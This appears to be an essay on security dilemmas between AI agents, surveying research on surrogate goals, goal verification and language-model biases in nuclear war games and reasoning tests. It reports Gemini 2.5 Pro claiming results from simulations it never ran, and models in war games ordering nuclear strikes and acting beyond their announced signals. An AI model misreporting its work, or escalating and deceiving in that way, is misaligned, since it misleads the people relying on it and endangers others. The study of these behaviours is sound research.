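If the laboratory agent can read goals reliably and arms against every greedy agent, a greedy freight agent loses 3 units a round. If the freight agent turned itself into a security seeker, both agents would show restraint and it would lose nothing, so the change would serve even its original goals. Reading goals reliably could therefore reduce greed as well as detect it, provided that the freight agent could not change back as soon as the laboratory agent disarmed. But an agent might also give itself a taste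 for revenge so that others would believe its threats.

Clifton discusses a related proposal called a surrogate goal. An agent would care, or act as if it cared, about something it doesn't really value, and would make this slightly easier to threaten than the things it does value. Extortionists would then threaten the surrogate, and carrying out the threat would do little real harm. This too requires that others can verify the new goal. They must also believe that the agent will respond to threats against it as it would have responded to threats against its real goals.

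### Doubts that better tools could and could not remove

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni 2022), a series of essays for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two ways advanced AIs might fail to avoid conflict. There may be no available outcome that all of them prefer to fighting. Or there may be such an outcome, but the AIs may be capable enough to fight without being capable enough to avoid it. Two security seekers prefer mutual restraint to fighting, so only the second possibility applies to them. Their chance of avoiding conflict therefore depends on whether they can read each other's goals and bind each other to restraint before they can destroy each other.

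Much of what the laboratory agent doesn't know about the freight agent is already fixed, such as whether its weights encode a greedy goal and whether the data centre is running the disclosed program. Better interpretability tools and more trustworthy hardware could greatly reduce these doubts, and no known result rules that out for the limited questions that matter most, such as whether a program will arm first. But developers might have to prepare early. Clifton asks whether engineers must make certain choices at the outset for AI systems to be open to one another later. If a developer designs an agent to be unreadable, it may be unable to reassure a rival that becomes frightened.

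Other facts exist but are too dangerous to reveal or take too much computation to work out. The freight agent will not publish the location of its backups, because they protect it only while hidden. Predicting an equally powerful agent exactly could use up all the computing power that the agents were trying to save. Zero-knowledge proofs, trusted inspectors and simple rules for using dangerous resources would each reduce the danger or the computation. The remaining doubt would depend on the stakes, since agents with more to lose have more reason both to keep secrets and to demand disclosure from others.

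Inspecting an agent's current goals cannot reveal a choice a developer has yet to make, or how the agent will react to events nobody has foreseen. Suppose the laboratory agent could read the freight agent's current goals perfectly, and the only remaining danger was a 2 percent chance that retraining would make the freight agent greedy before the next inspection. With the earlier payoffs, the laboratory agent could easily accept that risk. If being caught unarmed meant losing 100 units instead of 10, it would hold back only if the risk were about 1 percent or less, so it would arm even though it knew the freight agent was currently peaceful. Inspecting four times as often might cut the risk to about half a percent and make restraint safe again, but only if the laboratory agent still had time to defend itself after discovering that the freight agent had changed.

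## Whether present AI systems are free of these biases

If AI agents made none of the errors Jervis described, they would have fewer and slower spirals even when they could not read each other's goals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some scholars hope artificial general intelligence will be less prone to the cognitive limits and emotions that distort human decisions, while James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, warns that systems trained partly on human data will carry human biases. Researchers can now test language models for some of these errors, and the results vary a good deal by error.

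### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. As Payne notes, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios.

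On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored each one from −95 to 1,000 so he could measure how far each forecast missed and in which direction.

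| Model | Average miss, in points | Average lean | Forecasts within 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% |

There is little direct research on how readily language models attribute hostile intent, and Gemini's forecasts are the closest thing to a measurement. They overestimated how much its rivals would escalate, which Payne thinks may explain its aggressive responses. GPT-5.2's forecasts underestimated escalation. Errors caused only by ambiguous evidence should roughly even out over a couple of hundred forecasts, so errors that consistently lean one way look like misperception.

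Another possible explanation is that each forecast had to be a single action. Suppose a rival chooses an action worth 125 points 90 percent of the time and one worth 850 points the other 10 percent. A forecaster that always predicts the first action is right 90 percent of the time, but its forecasts are 72.5 points too low on average. Rare, sudden jumps could therefore explain some of GPT-5.2's underestimation. The same effect could explain Gemini's overestimation only if its rivals usually escalated and occasionally held back.

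The scale also magnifies forecast errors near the top. The eleven non-nuclear steps, from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, span 97 points, while the step up from limited nuclear use is worth 125. The forecasts also covered conduct rather than motives, so the scores don't show whether a model predicted escalation because it treated its rival as greedy or as afraid.

Payne's briefings gave the models some reason to expect the worst. One side's briefing described its opponent as ideologically driven, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and the other's described its opponent as an imperialist power determined to keep its hegemony. But every model played both sides, so the briefings don't explain why Gemini and GPT-5.2 leaned in opposite directions.

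The most damaging misreadings came in scenarios with a deadline. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes on the 19th. Gemini had just predicted an all-out conventional effort, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. A careful reasoner would have given that habit less weight, since past restraint is weak evidence of what a player will do when restraint means certain defeat. However, the scenarios with deadlines also involved different crises, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the crisis itself.

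### The same scenario with different players

One of Payne's scenarios is a territorial dispute in which allies are watching and will defect if their leader backs down. He compares three games of this scenario. Claude and Gemini escalated fast, reaching a threat to destroy cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude played for 19 turns, and the most severe action was a nuclear attack on a military base in the other side's homeland. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran the full 40 turns. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons, although one slowly lost territory.

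This seems to support the misperception view. The game with Gemini, which overestimated its rivals, escalated furthest, while two copies of GPT-5.2, which underestimated its rivals, stayed fairly calm. But that calm may also have come from a bias, the kind Jervis saw in Britain's treatment of Hitler. Claude is harder for this view to explain. Its forecasts had almost no bias in either direction, but predicting its rivals accurately evidently did not restrain it, since it escalated readily. When it played itself in a different scenario, it reached nuclear use by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7.

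GPT-5.2 did not spiral when it played itself, which is evidence against the strongest version of the view that uncertainty is enough, in which anarchy and hidden intentions always produce a spiral. The result is consistent with the narrower version, in which a spiral occurs only when doubts are large given the stakes, because players in the same situation can have different doubts. The games also included accidents. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme than intended, and only the player who took the action knew that this was an accident. At least one such accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's analysis suggests that such one-sided misreadings are especially hard to recover from.

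These games offer little support for the view that security seekers can show that they are security seekers. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from symbolic gestures to surrender, but none did so in any game. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 percent of choices. GPT-5.2's restraint did give its rivals accurate information, and they often rated it highly credible. They then escalated because they expected it not to respond, which is how a greedy agent treats a security seeker.

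Payne's rules rewarded escalation. A side that escalated further than its rival generally gained territory, every gain was the other side's loss, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that wanted to win therefore did better by exploiting a restrained rival than by matching its restraint. Preferring exploitation to mutual restraint is a greedy preference, so the games did not test a security dilemma in the strict sense.

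The players may not have had the same goals. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 acquired a preference for avoiding escalation from training in which human raters rewarded harmless answers, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the two copies of GPT-5.2 behaved like security seekers in a game designed for greedy players. Their peace would then reflect their goals and would be little evidence of how well they perceived each other. Against Claude in the same scenario, GPT-5.2 never went above 250 points, so Claude's climb to 575 was a one-sided advance rather than a spiral. Each of these pairings also played the scenario only once, so a single accident could have changed the result.

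### Holding on to a belief and looking for support

Controlled experiments can isolate particular errors better than a war game can. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested nine models for confirmation bias. A program generated chains of general rules about things with invented names, so that no model could answer from memory, and then revealed new facts one at a time. After each fact, the model had to decide whether a conclusion still held. Nearly all the models did better when the new fact supported their previous answer than when it overturned that answer. Several correctly noted that a fact weakened the conclusion but kept it anyway.

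The result could reflect inertia rather than a preference for one's own beliefs, because a model that never changed its answer would get every supporting fact right and every defeating fact wrong. The distinction hardly matters for a spiral, because both agents stay armed if the laboratory agent accepts that a concession is evidence of peaceful goals but keeps treating the freight agent as greedy.

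People also tend to look for evidence that fits what they already think. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for this tendency with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples, and learns whether each one fits. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6, and the player guesses that each number must be two more than the last. If the player tests only triples like 8, 10 and 12, the answer will always be yes, even if the real rule is just that the numbers increase.

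Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of tests that contradicted a model's current guess by the number that fitted it. Without special instructions, the ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model ran mostly confirming tests. In Wason's study of people, the ratio averaged 1.79 for those whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for those whose first announced rule was wrong. A confirming test can be useful because it can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule, but the hidden rules in these puzzles were generally broad.

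Reasoning before answering helped models solve the puzzle but did not make them test their guesses any harder. Turning on reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model raised its success rate from 33 to 41 percent but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14. Model size made little difference to the ratio. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had ratios of 0.15, 0.19 and 0.14, though they solved 21, 34 and 41 percent of the puzzles.

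In the same study, models that tested their guesses harder generally solved more puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved the most at 73 percent, had one of the highest ratios, 0.66. Simple instructions to try opposites, or to keep track of two complementary rules, raised the reasoning models' average success from 42 to 56 percent.

The laboratory agent would face a similar choice of tests if it suspected the freight agent of greed. It would do better to check whether the freight agent had ever passed up a chance to exploit a fault than to watch for more purchases, because that check could show the suspicion was wrong.

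Fewer studies relevant to conflict have examined attribution error, the tendency to explain behavior by character and overlook circumstances. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports attribution biases in three open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, when they interpret social media messages, and finds that extra information in the prompt reduces them. This error resembles mistaking a rival's disorganization for a plan, but interpreting a social media message is very different from interpreting an arms purchase.

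### How closely models follow Bayes's rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared how far a model's probabilities moved after new evidence with how far they should have moved under Bayes' theorem, given the model's own probabilities. They tested models trained only to predict text, with up to about 14 billion parameters. The correlation between the actual and expected changes rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model they tested, and larger models nearly always did better.

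Every model still updated its beliefs too little. On the scale of log odds, where Bayes's rule adds up evidence, the models moved between 30 and 48 percent as far as they should have. An agent that updates this little is slow to raise its suspicion and slow to lower it. Suppose the laboratory agent puts the chance that the freight agent is greedy at 25 percent, and then sees a quiet period, which is seven times as likely from a security seeker as from a greedy agent. Its suspicion should fall to less than 5 percent. If it moved only 30 percent as far, its suspicion would still be about 16 percent, above the 12.5 percent limit, and it would stay armed.

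Newer models do much better if they can reason before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments. The models received the correct prior and the probability of each result for each protein. Without reasoning, every model ended up giving the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian reasoner did. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

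A harder version of the task had no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but then reported results from simulations it had not run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and performed as well as their Bayesian benchmark.

Filbry and colleagues also found that models often contradict themselves between conversations. When they asked for related probabilities in separate chats, models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini broke them in 10 percent of cases and a Gemma model in one of 30. An AI agent that deals with its neighbour in many separate sessions may therefore have no single estimate of how dangerous that neighbour is, unless it keeps a record.

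The leaders Jervis described misjudged how likely a peaceful rival would be to take the actions they saw. The protein task gives the model the corresponding probability, so a model could score perfectly on it and still err when it had to estimate such probabilities itself.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which repeated a human experiment with GPT-4o and Claude, shows how extreme those estimates can be. In one part, 99 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 96 percent of Claude's implied an infinite likelihood ratio, meaning the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false. Most of their final probabilities were 95 percent or higher. In a related test, the models' final probabilities roughly matched what their own figures implied. By the same logic, an agent that thought no security seeker would buy spare computing power would be certain after one purchase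 that the buyer was greedy.

Telling a model to follow Bayes's rule does not reliably make it do so. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant over several rounds. Large models tracked the correct probabilities moderately well, but both large and small models still deviated from Bayesian updating when the prompt told them to use it.

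More capable models are thus clearly better at the calculation, especially with reasoning and code. The evidence that they are better at looking for evidence against a belief, or at giving up a belief that has been discredited, is much weaker. Developers have released stronger models since most of these experiments, so some of the gaps may have narrowed.

### An unbiased agent in biased company

Even if one developer built an unbiased agent, it would have to deal with biased ones. Suppose the freight agent is unbiased, but the laboratory agent thinks that only 10 percent of security seekers build up, when the true figure is 30 percent. Both are peaceful, and the laboratory agent starts with a suspicion of 4 percent. After seeing the freight agent's holiday purchase, the laboratory agent raises its suspicion to 27 percent and arms, whereas an unbiased agent in its position would have raised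 its suspicion only to 11 percent and held back.

The freight agent now has to interpret the laboratory agent's decision to arm. If it knows that the laboratory agent started at 4 percent and assumes that the other agent reasons correctly, it will conclude that only a greedy agent would have armed, and will be wrongly certain that the laboratory agent is greedy. If it instead thinks that half of all peaceful agents have this bias, its suspicion rises only from 10 to 18 percent. If it knew that the laboratory agent had the bias, its suspicion would stay at 10 percent, though it would still have to protect itself as long as the other agent was armed.

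Knowing about the bias is most useful to the freight agent before the purchase. It could foresee the reaction and rent extra capacity for the season instead of buying it, or do without if the purchase is worth less than the 3 units a round that both agents lose by arming. It might learn how the laboratory agent reacts by watching that agent deal with a third one it knows to be peaceful.

An agent can update its beliefs correctly without assuming that others do, and that assumption is false when some of the others are biased. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's 2018 argument that an AI programmed to expect rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Payne thought that AI's reliance on pattern recognition made it poorly suited to tasks that require empathy and an understanding of context. His argument is a conjecture about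 a machine that did not exist at the time. It is a good argument against building the assumption into an AI system, but an ideal reasoner would not make the assumption without evidence.

In Payne's 2026 games, Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but in the middle range of the escalation scale it went beyond its announcement 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne considers it a deliberate strategy, and if so, GPT-5.2 mistook it for an error. An agent that expects every rival to be rational may see malice in a frightened overreaction, but an agent that is too ready to see errors may excuse a real attack. It needs to consider both possibilities and use the rival's record to judge between them.

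### How experiments could separate the accounts

The behavior of present models can disprove the idea that AI agents avoid human errors simply because they are machines, but it cannot show what agents without those errors would do. If two models spiral into hostility, their biases may be the cause, and if two others stay at peace, they may be too trusting or may have learned in training to avoid conflict.

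A better experiment would replace Payne's contest for territory with an assurance game in which each model knows its own type but not the other's. It would keep the payoffs and the available evidence fixed and vary only how well the models reason. Experimenters could let some models calculate probabilities with code, as Filbry and colleagues did, and instruct them to look for evidence against their suspicions, as Jhaveri and colleagues did. If spirals between security seekers disappeared as the models improved, the misperception view would gain support. If spirals continued between models whose probabilities were close to correct, that would be good evidence that uncertainty alone can cause them, at least for those payoffs.

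The experimenters would need to run many games for each pairing and check that the models acted on their probability estimates. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. A model like that could stay out of a spiral even if its estimates justified arming.
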